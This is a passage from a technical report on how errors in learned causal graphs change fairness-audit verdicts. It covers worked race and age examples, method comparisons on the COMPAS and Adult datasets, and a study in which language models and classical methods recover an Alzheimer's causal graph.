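The total effect falls by only a fifth, because most of it already ran through age. The new total is slightly larger than the earlier indirect effect of 0.16. Non-white people make up most of the younger group, so pooling the races makes youth look a little more damaging than it is.

An auditor could also use the raw gap as the total effect, as Binkytė and colleagues do when a graph has no confounders. She would then report a total effect of 0.21, a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 0.168. The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.042 less than the total, which is a sign that the graph lacks an edge.

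Losing the same direct edge is more serious if age is a confounder. The graph becomes race ← age → label, which has no causal path from race to the label, so the total effect drops from 0.05 to zero. This graph is also equivalent to race → age → label, so the data fit a total effect of 0.168 and a total effect of zero equally well.

### How sample size and the significance level decide

PC deletes an edge as soon as one test accepts independence, as the pseudocode in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) shows. For yes-or-no data, a common test uses the likelihood-ratio statistic G², which measures how much better a model with the edge fits the data than a model without it. In these 1,000 records, G² for race and the label is about 2.5 with age held fixed. PC would keep the edge only if G² were above 5.99 at a significance level of 0.05, or above 9.21 at 0.01, so it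 deletes the edge at either level.

If the shares stay the same, G² grows in proportion to the number of records. PC would need about 2,400 records to keep the edge at the 0.05 level and about 3,700 at the 0.01 level. GES with the standard BIC penalty would need about 7,000. An auditor with 5,000 such records would find direct discrimination with PC but not with GES.

PC's result also varies by chance from sample to sample. If the shares in the table are the true probabilities, PC would keep the edge in about 28 percent of samples of 1,000 records at the 0.05 significance level, and in about 11 percent at the 0.01 level. The auditor would need about 5,500 records for an 80 percent chance of keeping the edge at the 0.01 level.

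Lowering the significance level makes this audit more lenient, because PC then requires stronger evidence to keep an edge. *Shaky Structures* (2025), which examined causal graphs in software analytics, found that changing this setting alone made the graphs unstable, and that lowering it left them with fewer edges and eventually almost none.

In *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, Malinsky (2024) objects that PC deletes an edge whenever a test fails to find a relation, even though that failure is weak evidence that no relation exists, particularly when the test has little power. In the example, the direct effect estimated from 1,000 records has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.12. An auditor who keeps the edge can report that range, which includes both zero and substantial discrimination, but if PC deletes the edge, she reports an effect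 of exactly zero.

Malinsky proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that the method removes an edge only if the data show that the association is smaller than a tolerance the analyst chose. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, 1,000 records would not be enough to remove the edge between race and the label. This seems the better default for an audit, since the usual rule is more likely to clear a company with few records.

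This approach can leave extra edges in the graph, but they do less damage than missing ones. If the tool ignored race, an auditor who drew the direct edge anyway would estimate an effect close to zero, with somewhat more statistical noise. Malinsky notes more generally that a graph with too few edges can bias estimates, while one with too many still allows consistent estimates, which approach the truth as data accumulate.

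In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) measured the effect of changing one edge, using simulated credit applicants. They built in direct discrimination against women, then calculated the share of decisions that would change if gender changed along forbidden paths only. With the correct graph, the share was 0.430. Leaving out the edge from gender to the decision reduced it to 0.012, the same as in their baseline data without discrimination, while adding a false edge instead raised it only to 0.445. The experiment tested only one simulated bias, but the result for the missing edge is to be expected, because leaving that edge out assumes that the effect the audit is trying to measure doesn't exist.

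### Losing the edge between race and age

Deleting the edge between race and age leaves race → label ← age. This graph implies that race and age are independent, but 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are under 30. Any reasonable test would detect that difference in 1,000 records. The edge could still be missing if an expert ruled it out in advance, or if the auditor borrowed a graph from a place where the two groups had similar ages.

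In this graph age is neither a mediator nor a confounder, so the auditor may choose whether to adjust for it. Her estimate is 0.21 without the adjustment and 0.05 with it. Either would count as a direct effect, because the graph has no mediators. If she skipped the adjustment because it is simpler to do so, she would report direct discrimination about four times as large as the actual difference between people of the same age.

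Su and Henckel (2022), in *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment*, use this kind of disagreement to check the graph. If a graph is correct, all its valid adjustment sets give the same total effect, apart from sampling error. Their formal test for linear models rejects the graph when the estimates differ by too much. By the same reasoning, the gap between 0.21 and 0.05 is a clear warning that the graph here may be wrong.

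The check can miss a wrong graph. In one of Su and Henckel's examples, every adjustment set that a wrong graph allows gives an effect of 1.5, so the estimates agree even though the true effect is 1. The check also can't detect a reversed arrow between race and age, because it needs two estimates to compare and each graph allows only one. That estimate is unadjusted if age is a mediator and adjusted for age if age is a confounder.

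Always adjusting for more variables doesn't solve the problem either. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives an example in which adjusting for either of two variables would be enough, but adjusting for both protects against more missing edges. In the race and age example, however, adjusting for age gives the right total effect only if the missing arrow runs from age to race. If it runs from race to age, the adjustment removes the 0.16 that passes through age, leaving only the direct effect.

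### Losing every route from the protected attribute

Any causal effect of race must start with an arrow out of race. Suppose a tool ignores race and age but uses prior convictions, so the only causal path from race to the label is race → priors → label. If the discovery method misses the edge between race and priors, the total, direct and indirect effects are all zero, however large the observed gap is. The auditor then has no effect to estimate, and so no confidence interval to show how uncertain the zero is.

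A wrong arrow further along the route has the same result. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) analyses a chain X → Y → Z in which each link has a strength of 0.2, so the effect of X on Z is only 0.04. If a test misses this weak relation, PC removes the edge between X and Z without holding Y fixed. It then treats Y as a collider and draws X → Y ← Z. In an audit, race → priors → score would become race → priors ← score, and the graph would show no effect of race on the score even though both links are still there.

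Faltenbacher and colleagues point out that this graph agrees with every test PC ran, so the output contains no warning. Supplying the time order would catch the error.

*Causal Humility* (2026), which compares graphs of race, sex and salary, recommends careful wording for such cases. An auditor can report that she identified no causal pathway from race under a given specification, which is a much weaker claim than saying that race has no influence on the outcome. The paper also distinguishes between pathways that are absent from a graph and those that are unresolved because the method could not orient their edges.

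### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can prevent the auditor from calculating a correct number, even if she knows exactly where that cause belongs in the graph. According to *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016), the mediation formula requires that, after the auditor adjusts for the recorded covariates, no hidden common cause remains between the protected attribute and the outcome, the attribute and the mediator, or the mediator and the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) compares these three conditions to an experiment that randomises both the attribute and the mediator.

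The fourth condition is that the label a person would receive at a given race and age is independent of the age at which the police would have arrested that person had they been of another race. Nobody can observe both situations for the same person, so no experiment can test this condition directly.

Perhaps the police arrest non-white people younger and the non-white population is also younger for historical reasons. Let δ be the part of the 40-point age difference that race causes, which we can't determine from the records. Being young raises the chance of a label by 0.40 in both groups, so the total effect is 0.05 + 0.40 × δ. If δ is 0.4, the total effect is 0.21, as in the mediator graph. If δ is zero, it is 0.05, as in the confounder graph. If race causes half the age difference, it is 0.13.

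**Age and the label.** Suppose age is a mediator, and unrecorded poverty, equally common in both groups, leads to earlier arrests and also raises the risk score. The total effect is still 0.21, because nothing confounds race itself, but the auditor can no longer separate the direct effect from the part that runs through age. If being non-white also leads to earlier arrests, a white defendant who was young at arrest is more likely to be poor than a non-white one. Comparing people of the same age then compares non-white defendants with white defendants who are poorer on average, so the difference of 0.05 may understate the direct effect.

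If an unrecorded factor such as neighbourhood is linked to race and also affects the label, the auditor cannot calculate even the total effect of race on the label. Adjusting for age does not help, because age is not on the path that runs through the unrecorded factor.

An auditor can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn her verdict. Kareem and Çeliktaş added one of increasing strength to their simulated data. At the strongest setting, the lower confidence limit for the share of affected decisions was still about 0.21, well above their compliance threshold of 0.05. The size of the harm was uncertain, but none of the confounders they tried changed the verdict.

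### Which errors affect which measures

The figures below come from the race, age and label example. The observed gap remains 0.21 throughout, because calculating it requires no graph.

| Error in the graph | Measures it moves | Measures it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator treated as a confounder | Total (0.21 → 0.05), indirect (0.16 → 0), spurious (0 → 0.16) | Direct, if race adds the same amount at every age |
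| Direct edge lost, age a mediator | Direct (0.05 → 0), total through the graph (0.21 → 0.168), indirect (0.16 → 0.168) | Total, if read from the raw gap |
| Direct edge lost, age a confounder | Total and direct (0.05 → 0), spurious (0.16 → 0.168 through the graph) | Indirect (0) |
| Race–age edge lost, age a mediator | Indirect (0.16 → 0); also total (0.21 → 0.05) with adjustment, or direct (0.05 → 0.21) without | Direct with adjustment; total without |
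| Race–age edge lost, age a confounder | Spurious (0.16 → 0); also total and direct (0.05 → 0.21) without adjustment | Indirect (0); total and direct with adjustment |
| Only edge out of race lost | Total, and whichever of direct or indirect that edge carried, become 0 | Any effect that was already 0 |
| False direct edge added, no hidden causes | None with enough data, though estimates are less precise | All |
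| Hidden cause of race and age overlooked | Total, indirect, spurious | Direct, if race adds the same amount at every age |
| Hidden cause of age and the label overlooked, age a mediator | Direct, indirect | Total |
| Hidden cause of race and the label overlooked | Total, direct, spurious, and usually indirect | None in general |

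## Disagreement on the recidivism and income datasets

In 2023 Binkytė and colleagues ran several discovery methods on the same real datasets and compared the effects each resulting graph implied. Two of these datasets are standard in fairness research: the COMPAS records from Broward County, and Adult, a US census extract whose outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

### How the 2023 comparison worked

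Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, FCI and GES in the software package TETRAD, with a significance level of 0.01 for the independence tests. They built the Suppes-Bayes networks (SBCNs) with Bonchi and colleagues' original code. They left out LiNGAM because both datasets mix continuous and categorical variables. The only outside knowledge they supplied was the time order of the variables, given as tiers.

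| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,915 | 32,561 |
| Protected attribute | Race | Sex |
| Outcome | Violent reoffending within two years | Income above $50,000 |
| Tier 1 | Race, sex, age | Sex, age |
| Tier 2 | Prior convictions | Education, marital status |
| Tier 3 | Reoffending | Income, type of employer, weekly hours |
| Redlining if a mediator | Age, sex | Age, marital status |
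| Explaining if a mediator | Prior convictions | Education |

PC, FCI and GES can leave edges undirected, which makes it unclear whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Binkytė and colleagues directed these edges in every way that created no new collider, calculated the effects for each version and reported the range. The range covers uncertainty about the directions, but not sampling error or the chance that the method missed an edge.

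A positive effect in their results means a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women. They call this discrimination, which is an awkward word for the COMPAS results, because the outcome is actual reoffending and nobody decides whether a defendant reoffends. An effect of race on reoffending might reflect poverty or policing, but it does not show that the COMPAS tool treats anyone unfairly. (A later section covers an analysis of the tool's own scores.)

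### COMPAS: the total effect and the direct edge

The raw gap in reoffending between non-white and white defendants was 0.125. The total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph.

The high value comes from graphs in which neither age nor sex is a confounder, such as those where race causes both, so the total effect equals the raw gap. Both PC and GES allow such graphs. The low value comes only from FCI's graph, where age and sex are both confounders. PC's graph cannot produce it, because arrows from both age and sex into race would create a collider that PC did not find.

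The methods also differed on the direct edge from race to reoffending, which appeared in the PC and FCI graphs but not in the GES and SBCN graphs. Binkytė and colleagues count any direct effect as unfair, so under their rule only the PC and FCI graphs show this kind of unfairness.

They suggest that the threshold for accepting an edge may be responsible, which is plausible for a sample of this size. In roughly Gaussian data with 5,915 records, PC at the 0.01 level keeps an edge if the partial correlation is above about 0.033, while the cutoff for GES with the standard penalty is about 0.038. The COMPAS variables are not Gaussian, so the real thresholds differ, but one method could easily keep a weak edge that the other drops.

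### Three graphs from one run of PC

An auditor who used only PC would still have several answers, because PC left two edges undirected, race – age and race – sex. Of the four ways to direct them, one creates the forbidden collider, so three graphs fit the independences equally well. The table combines results from the published study and the 2022 preprint, in which Binkytė and colleagues also give the direct effects.

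| Directions | Indirect effect through redlining variables | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| race → age, race → sex | 0.096 | −0.012 |
| race → age, sex → race | −0.018 | 0.067 |
| age → race, race → sex | −0.064 | Between the other two |

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) attributes a threshold of 0.05 to British sex discrimination law of 1975. At this threshold, the first graph leads to a verdict of only indirect discrimination, and the second to a verdict of only direct discrimination.

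Binkytė and colleagues describe the change from 0.096 to −0.064 as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which holding another variable fixed reverses a relationship. But the figures are hard to reconcile. When age is a confounder, the redlining part can run only through sex, and it is −0.064. When age is a mediator, making sex a mediator as well adds 0.114. The route through sex would therefore have to favour non-white defendants in the first case and harm them in the second.

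The size is also implausible. If men reoffended 15 percentage points more often than women, an effect through sex could reach 0.114 only if the share of men differed between the two racial groups by 76 percentage points. Some of the swing therefore probably comes from the statistical models that split the effect into parts, so an auditor should not rely heavily on the change of sign. The total effect is more trustworthy because estimating it requires adjusting only for age and sex.

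### Arrows that subject knowledge rules out

Race does not change anyone's age or sex. But all three graphs in PC's equivalence class contain race → age, race → sex or both, so none is credible as it stands. Only FCI's graph avoids these arrows, and it gives a total effect of 0.050. The rest of the range, up to 0.125, depends on treating age or sex as caused by race.

Race could still affect the age at which the police arrest someone, as in the previous section's worked example. In the COMPAS data, this effect would appear through which people are in the records. Binkytė and colleagues kept only Black and white defendants who received a COMPAS score within 30 days of their arrest. In such a sample, race and age can be related even if they are unrelated among the county's residents.

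Suppose a town has 1,000 residents in each of four groups: young white, older white, young non-white and older non-white people. The police arrest 10 percent of the young white residents, 20 percent of the young non-white residents and 5 percent of the older residents of either race. Of the 150 white people arrested, 100 are young (67 percent). Of the 250 non-white people arrested, 200 are young (80 percent). A discovery method run only on the arrest data finds a link between race and age, and PC has to include an edge to account for it. If the police had instead arrested non-white people at twice the white rate at every age, 67 percent of those arrested in both groups would be young and there would be no link.

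Adjusting for age deals with this link, but not with other problems that selection can cause. If the police arrest non-white people on weaker grounds, the non-white defendants in the data will include more people who were unlikely to reoffend. Comparing them with white defendants of the same age and sex would then understate any effect of race on reoffending. So 0.050 is the most defensible of the published totals, but it may be biased too.

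### Adult: agreement on the total, disagreement on the route

On the Adult income dataset, the total effect of sex on income was 0.196 with age as a mediator and 0.157 with age as a confounder. PC, FCI and GES all left the edge between sex and age undirected. Only the SBCN had a direct edge from sex to income, so the other three methods gave a direct effect of zero.

| Part of the effect | PC and FCI | GES |
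|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 |
| Through redlining variables (age, marital status) | −0.003 to 0.184 | 0.119 or more |
| Through the explaining variable (education) | 0.016 to 0.132 | −0.027 to 0 |

PC and FCI returned the same graph. In it, sex affects education, which affects income both directly and through marital status. The explained part is therefore positive: women's education accounts for some of their disadvantage. GES has no edge from sex to education. Its only explained route is sex → age → education → income, which gives a small negative value, −0.027. (This could happen if, for instance, the women in the data were younger and younger people were better educated.)

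The conflict over the sign depends on an arrow from sex to age, which nobody should accept because sex, like race, does not cause age. If age is a confounder, the methods still disagree substantially, since the explained part is zero under GES and up to 0.132 under PC and FCI. An employer could use the PC graph to argue in court that most of the gap runs through education, and the other side could use the GES graph to argue that none of it does.

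Studies also classify mixed paths differently. Binkytė and colleagues count the path sex → education → marital status → income as explained. Zhang and colleagues count any path through a redlining variable as indirect discrimination, which would include this one. Two auditors with the same graph and the same numbers could therefore report different amounts of indirect discrimination.

The redlining part in PC's and FCI's graph is as unstable as it was on COMPAS. It rises from −0.003 to 0.184 when the arrow between age and sex is reversed from age → sex to sex → age. As an explanation, Binkytė and colleagues suggest that young married women earn less because of motherhood, while older married women are freer to pursue a career. But reversing the arrow changes the total effect by only 0.039, so most of the increase must come from effects that the calculation previously assigned to education.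 A new path through age does not explain why those effects are now counted as redlining.

The GES graph may also be missing an edge. When age is treated as a confounder, the graph's only path from sex to income runs through marital status, and the effect along that path is 0.119. The total effect is 0.157, which leaves 0.038 unexplained. Effects of this kind need not add up exactly, and estimation error could contribute to the gap, but a missing edge from sex to income or a missing path through working hours would also produce it.

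### What the stable sign is worth

The total effect was positive in every graph for both datasets. Its largest value was two and a half times its smallest on COMPAS, and a quarter larger than its smallest on Adult.

The time tiers guaranteed much of the agreement on sign, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Only a variable in the first tier can cause race or sex. On COMPAS, an auditor can therefore adjust for age, sex, both or neither, which allows four possible total effects, whichever method produces the graph. On Adult there are only two. All the possible totals the study reports are positive, so a method could avoid a positive result only by finding no causal route. None of these totals accounts for an unrecorded common cause, such as neighbourhood, which could change the total more than the choice of adjustment does.

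One of the four further real datasets that Binkytė and colleagues analysed in the preprint contains 1,000 German loan applicants, and the question was whether sex affects default. GES found no causal path from sex to default, so all the effects were zero. PC gave a total effect between 0.021 and 0.074, with women at a disadvantage. FCI and the SBCN both found an indirect effect, but FCI's only path ran through the amount of credit and the SBCN's through age, so the verdict changed from acceptable to unacceptable.

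The larger effects varied less between methods. In the Dutch census, with 60,420 people, PC and FCI allowed 17 causal paths from sex to occupation and GES only four, yet the total effect was about 0.3 in size under every graph. Among 1,994 American communities, the total effect of racial composition on violent crime was between 0.303 and 0.394. LiNGAM found only a direct arrow, so the whole effect counted as direct, while the other methods attributed part of it to indirect paths through variables such as poverty and unemployment. Binkytė and colleagues point out that a flawed graph can still give the right total effect if nothing confounds the protected attribute. The same condition does not ensure that the split into direct and indirect effects is right.

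### The 2026 comparison on Adult

In *Causal Humility* (2026), Zanna and three colleagues returned to Adult and ran PC, GES and FCI on a wider set of variables, including race, occupation and family relationship. They then traced the directed paths to salary.

PC gave a direct edge from sex to salary, along with indirect routes through marital status, relationship, type of employer and weekly hours. GES gave a much sparser graph, which kept the direct edge from sex but had no directed path from race. In FCI's graph, marital status was the only highlighted attribute with a fully directed path to salary, while race, sex and age had none.

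An auditor with PC's graph could therefore report both direct and indirect effects of sex, while one with FCI's graph could report neither. This contrast arises partly because *Causal Humility* counts an FCI path only if every edge on it is fully directed, and treats the rest as unresolved. FCI often leaves a circle at the protected attribute because, unlike PC, it allows for hidden common causes. An auditor can resolve some of those circles herself if she is willing to assume that nothing unrecorded influences both a person's sex and their career.

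*Causal Humility* does not estimate effects, so it cannot show whether the extra routes in PC's graph transmit much of an effect. It presents the example as an illustration and proposes recording such disagreements in a document called a Causal Card, which a later section describes.

An earlier study of the Adult dataset, *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025), does report effect sizes. It compares PC and GES with methods that use GPT-4 to identify which variables cause which, and its figures pool the effects of age, sex and race on salary.

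| Method | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.1989 | 0.1872 | 0.3861 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.2066 | 0.0075 | 0.2142 |
| GPT-4, one pair of variables at a time | 3 | 401 | 0.2436 | 0.1457 | 0.3892 |
| GPT-4, one cause at a time | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4 with statistical scores | 1 | 0 | 0.0077 | 0 | 0.0077 |

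PC and GES give nearly the same direct effect, so their totals differ almost entirely because of the indirect effect. The language-model results vary far more. Depending on how the researchers queried GPT-4, the total is either the largest in the table or practically zero. Because of the pooling, none of these figures is comparable with the 0.157 to 0.196 that Binkytė and colleagues found for sex, and a large total might mostly reflect older people's higher earnings.

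Zanna and Sano conclude that auditors should choose a method to suit the fairness question. Nobody knows Adult's true causal graph, so their results cannot show which method was right about it. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) addresses this by building a partly synthetic version of Adult with known causal structure, confounding and noise.

### Why the direct edge from sex to income comes and goes

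PC and GES found no direct edge from sex to income in the 2023 study, but both found one in 2026. PC had also found one in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues ran it in TETRAD at the 0.01 significance level used in the 2023 study.

| Study | Records | Variables | Encoding | Direct edge from sex to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 65,123 | 11 | All binary | PC: yes |
| Binkytė and colleagues | 32,561 | 7 | Continuous and categorical; binary for the SBCN | PC, FCI, GES: no; SBCN: yes |
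| *Causal Humility* | Not reported | Wider set, including race and occupation | Not reported | PC, GES: yes; FCI: unresolved |

The 2016 study found a direct effect of only 0.025, below its threshold of 0.05, and an effect through marital status of 0.175. It concluded that Adult contained indirect but no direct discrimination against women. The 2023 study reached the same verdict on direct discrimination, although its graph was different. Under the stricter rule that any direct effect is unfair, the two studies would have reached opposite verdicts.

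The additional variables probably don't explain the extra edge between sex and income. If holding some set of the seven variables fixed makes sex and income independent, that set is still available when the analyst adds more. With imperfect tests, PC might never try that set, because earlier deletions determine which sets it considers. But in general, a longer list of variables gives PC more chances to remove the edge.

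The choice of variables does affect which causal paths an analyst can find. An analyst who leaves out occupation and relationship, as Binkytė and colleagues did, cannot find a path through either. Leaving out race also makes it impossible to answer any question about race and income.

**Encoding.** Zhang and colleagues reduced every variable to two values to save computing time, which can create a direct edge where none exists. Suppose sex affects income only through working hours, and the analyst records hours only as "under 40" or "40 and over". In the lower category, people who work 20 hours have a 5 percent chance of a high income, and people who work 35 hours have a 15 percent chance. If 80 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men in that category work 20 hours, and the rest work 35, then 7 percent of the women and 11 percent of the men have a high income. Sex still predicts income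 among people with the same recorded hours, so PC keeps the edge between sex and income.

Two-valued variables also make weak edges easier to detect. With education at its original 16 levels, a standard test of whether sex and income are related within each level needs a G² of 32.0 to be significant at the 0.01 level. With education reduced to two levels, it needs only 9.2. The 2023 study used a different test, designed for mixed data, but there too finer categories require more parameters, which makes a weak relation harder to detect.

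Both mechanisms favour a direct edge in binary data. The SBCN's result on Adult fits this pattern, since it was the only method in the 2023 study to use binary values there and the only one to find a direct edge. But the SBCN also defines cause differently and found no direct edge on COMPAS, so it is not a clean test of the pattern.

**Records.** Adult contains 48,842 records. Binkytė and colleagues used 32,561 of them, leaving out 16,281. The 2016 study used 65,123 records, exactly 16,281 more than the full dataset, so it probably included that part twice. Duplicate records make a weak relation look better supported than it is, which again makes PC more likely to keep an edge.

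Time tiers mostly determine the direction of an edge, so they do little to explain whether PC finds one between sex and income, but they can change the indirect routes. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used the same seven variables as the 2023 study but put income alone in the last tier, so any edge between hours and income had to point towards income. The 2023 study put hours and income in the same tier, which allowed income to cause hours, and none of the routes it lists from sex to income passes through hours. In the 2026 comparison, some of PC's routes pass through hours. *Causal Humility* does not report its tiers, significance level or independence test, so readers cannot tell from the paper which of these choices produced its graphs.

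Encoding is the most likely reason for the difference between the 2016 and 2023 graphs, but several choices changed at once. Binkytė and colleagues list the effect of preprocessing as future work. A direct test would run PC on the same records and the same seven variables, once as recorded and once in binary form. Computing time is hardly an obstacle. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016), which also found an arrow from sex to income in the binary data, reports that PC took 52 seconds on the binary Adult data and 75 minutes on the original.

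## Why a more accurate graph can give a worse verdict

Three later studies had a reference graph, which the comparisons on COMPAS and the real Adult data lacked. The reference graph either came from experts or was part of a simulation, and it made it possible to score each learned graph for accuracy separately from the fairness results. In two of the studies, the method whose graphs scored best missed most or all of the effect it was supposed to reveal.

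### How researchers score a graph

Precision is the share of arrows in the learned graph that also appear in the reference graph. Recall is the share of arrows in the reference graph that the learned graph contains. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges an analyst would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the reference graph, so lower is better.

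These scores treat reversed arrows differently. Under the definitions in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), a reversed arrow counts as one false arrow and one missed arrow in precision and recall, but as a single error in SHD. Some studies ignore direction.

All of these measures give every edge the same weight, while a fairness verdict may depend on just one. The Alzheimer's graph in the next study has 11 variables and 19 arrows, and the only route from sex to the cognitive score is sex → brain volume → score. Imagine two learned versions of it:

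| Learned graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD | Effect of sex on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks only sex → brain volume | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 | Zero |
| Has all 19 true arrows and 36 false ones | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 36 | Correct, given enough data |

The second graph connects every pair of variables, so it is useless as a description of the disease. But if it has no loops and there are no hidden common causes, the estimated strengths of its false arrows shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so the estimated effect of sex approaches its true value. The first graph is nearly perfect, but it gives an effect of zero however much data the auditor has.

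Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, make the same point with a graph of five variables. Adding one false arrow and reversing one arrow both give an SHD of 1, but the added arrow leaves all 20 calculated effects of one variable on another correct, while the reversed arrow makes eight of them wrong. Their structural intervention distance instead counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives a wrong total effect. They prove that this distance is zero exactly when the learned graph contains every true arrow, even if it also contains false ones.

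*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) generalises this measure and lets the analyst count only chosen pairs of variables. In an audit, the obvious pair is the protected attribute and the outcome. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) extends the approach to graphs with hidden confounders. These distances suit an audit better than F1 does, but they count wrong calculations without measuring the size of each error, and they still need a true graph for comparison.

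Even the ranking of methods by SHD depends on the shape of the test graph. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compares DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, which, like BOSS, searches for the graph with the best BIC score. FLOP came closer to the true graph on randomly generated graphs with 50 variables, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. DirectLiNGAM did better on simple chains of 50 variables, because FLOP found the links but could only guess their direction. The route race → priors → score is also a chain, so a method's success on random graphs is weak evidence that it will recover that route correctly.

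### Three ways to ask a language model for a graph

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, who ran the heart-failure study, also tested causal discovery methods on Alzheimer's disease. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), they compared four classical methods with three ways of asking a language model for a graph. The language model saw only the variables' names and descriptions and a short introduction to the topic, not the data.

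Each request gives the model one pair of variables, and the model outputs whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. Eleven variables therefore require 55 requests.

In LLM-BFS (short for breadth-first search), the language model builds the graph one cause at a time. It first lists the variables that nothing else in the graph causes, then goes through the variables one by one and lists what each causes. This takes at most 12 requests, but the model never revises an earlier answer.

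**Whole graphs.** The team's own method, GoT-CD, makes three requests in all:

1. The model proposes three complete graphs in response to a single prompt.
2. Ordinary code scores them, rewarding graphs without loops and penalising those with very few or very many arrows, and keeps the best two.
3. The model merges these two, using only arrows that at least one of them contains.
4. The model edits the result, removing weakly justified arrows and adding any clear direct causes that are missing.
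5. Code breaks any remaining loops, giving priority to arrows that appeared in more of the original proposals.

The reference graph comes from an earlier study. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that five experts each drew a graph, and the final version kept the arrows that at least two of them had drawn. The experts disagreed substantially, so the "true" graph here is a rough consensus.

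The advantage of the Alzheimer's graph is that language models are less likely to have memorized it. Srivastava and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 could list every arrow in Asia, a popular test graph about lung disease, when given only its name and variables. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports nearly the same result for the newer GPT-5-nano. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, LLM-BFS scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia but only 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph.

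### The Alzheimer's study: good graphs, wrong verdicts

Nagesh and colleagues used 100 simulated records that follow the expert graph. The outcome is the score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test of mental abilities. All relations are linear and every variable, even sex, follows a bell curve, so the results are not evidence about real patients.

For each learned graph, the effect of sex on the MoCA score was estimated by regressing every variable on its direct causes, multiplying the coefficients along each route from sex to the score, and adding up the products. Repeating this on 1,000 resampled versions of the data gave a 95 percent interval. The verdict was "negative" if the whole interval was below zero, "positive" if it was above zero, and "none" otherwise. With the reference graph, the effect was −0.572 (interval −0.695 to −0.440), so the correct verdict was "negative".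 On the full set of 1,000 records the effect was −0.604, so the small sample did not distort the reference much.

| Method | Runs | F1 | SHD | Runs with the true route | Runs with a wrong verdict | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoT-CD | 5 | 0.691 | 9.4 | 0 | 5 | 0 to 0.053 |
| LLM-BFS | 5 | 0.653 | 13.0 | 2 | 3 | −0.782 to 0 |
| Language model, pair by pair | 5 | 0.586 | 17.8 | 1 | 4 | −0.604 to 0.520 |
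| GES | 1 | 0.650 | 12 | 1 | 0 | −0.843 |
| DAGMA | 1 | 0.522 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NOTEARS | 1 | 0.426 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PC | 1 | 0.312 | Not reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(F1 and SHD are averages for the methods with five runs.)

GoT-CD had the most accurate graphs but gave the wrong verdict in all five of its runs. LLM-BFS was wrong in three of five, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. Altogether, 12 of the 15 language-model runs gave the wrong verdict. The study shows that a method can score well on graph accuracy and still give the wrong verdict, but it doesn't show that more accurate graphs generally give worse verdicts.

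All five GoT-CD graphs contained the arrow from brain volume to the MoCA score, and none contained the arrow from sex to brain volume. In the logs, all 15 initial proposals had at least one arrow out of sex, but only one had the arrow to brain volume. Merging kept at least one arrow out of sex in four of the five runs, including the arrow to brain volume in one run. The editing step, in which the prompt told the model to remove weakly justified arrows, then deleted every arrow out of sex in three of those four runs, including the run with the arrow to brain volume. This step raised the average F1 from 0.680 to 0.691, but it also removed the only correct path from sex to the MoCA score that had survived merging.

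The effect was calculated by adding up the routes from sex to the MoCA score, and this contributed to the error. In four of the five GoT-CD graphs, sex had no arrows, so there were no routes to add and the effect came out as zero. But nothing causes a patient's sex, so the total effect is just the raw relation between sex and the score. An auditor could have estimated it with a simple regression and no graph, although less precisely. That estimate would have conflicted with the four graphs, which imply that sex and the score are unrelated. GoT-CD could not detect the conflict because it did not use the records.

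In the fifth graph, the only route from sex to the score was a false direct arrow, and its estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. This is expected because the regression also held brain volume fixed, and in the reference graph sex affects the score only through brain volume.

The classical methods PC, NOTEARS and DAGMA found no route from sex to the MoCA score. For PC, the small sample is one likely reason. With 100 records and a significance level of 0.05, PC drops an edge if a partial correlation is below about 0.2. PC's output also had undirected edges. The researchers treated these as pairs of opposite arrows, then removed arrows until no loops remained, which can choose a direction arbitrarily. An auditor should therefore not read PC's zero as a firm finding of no effect.

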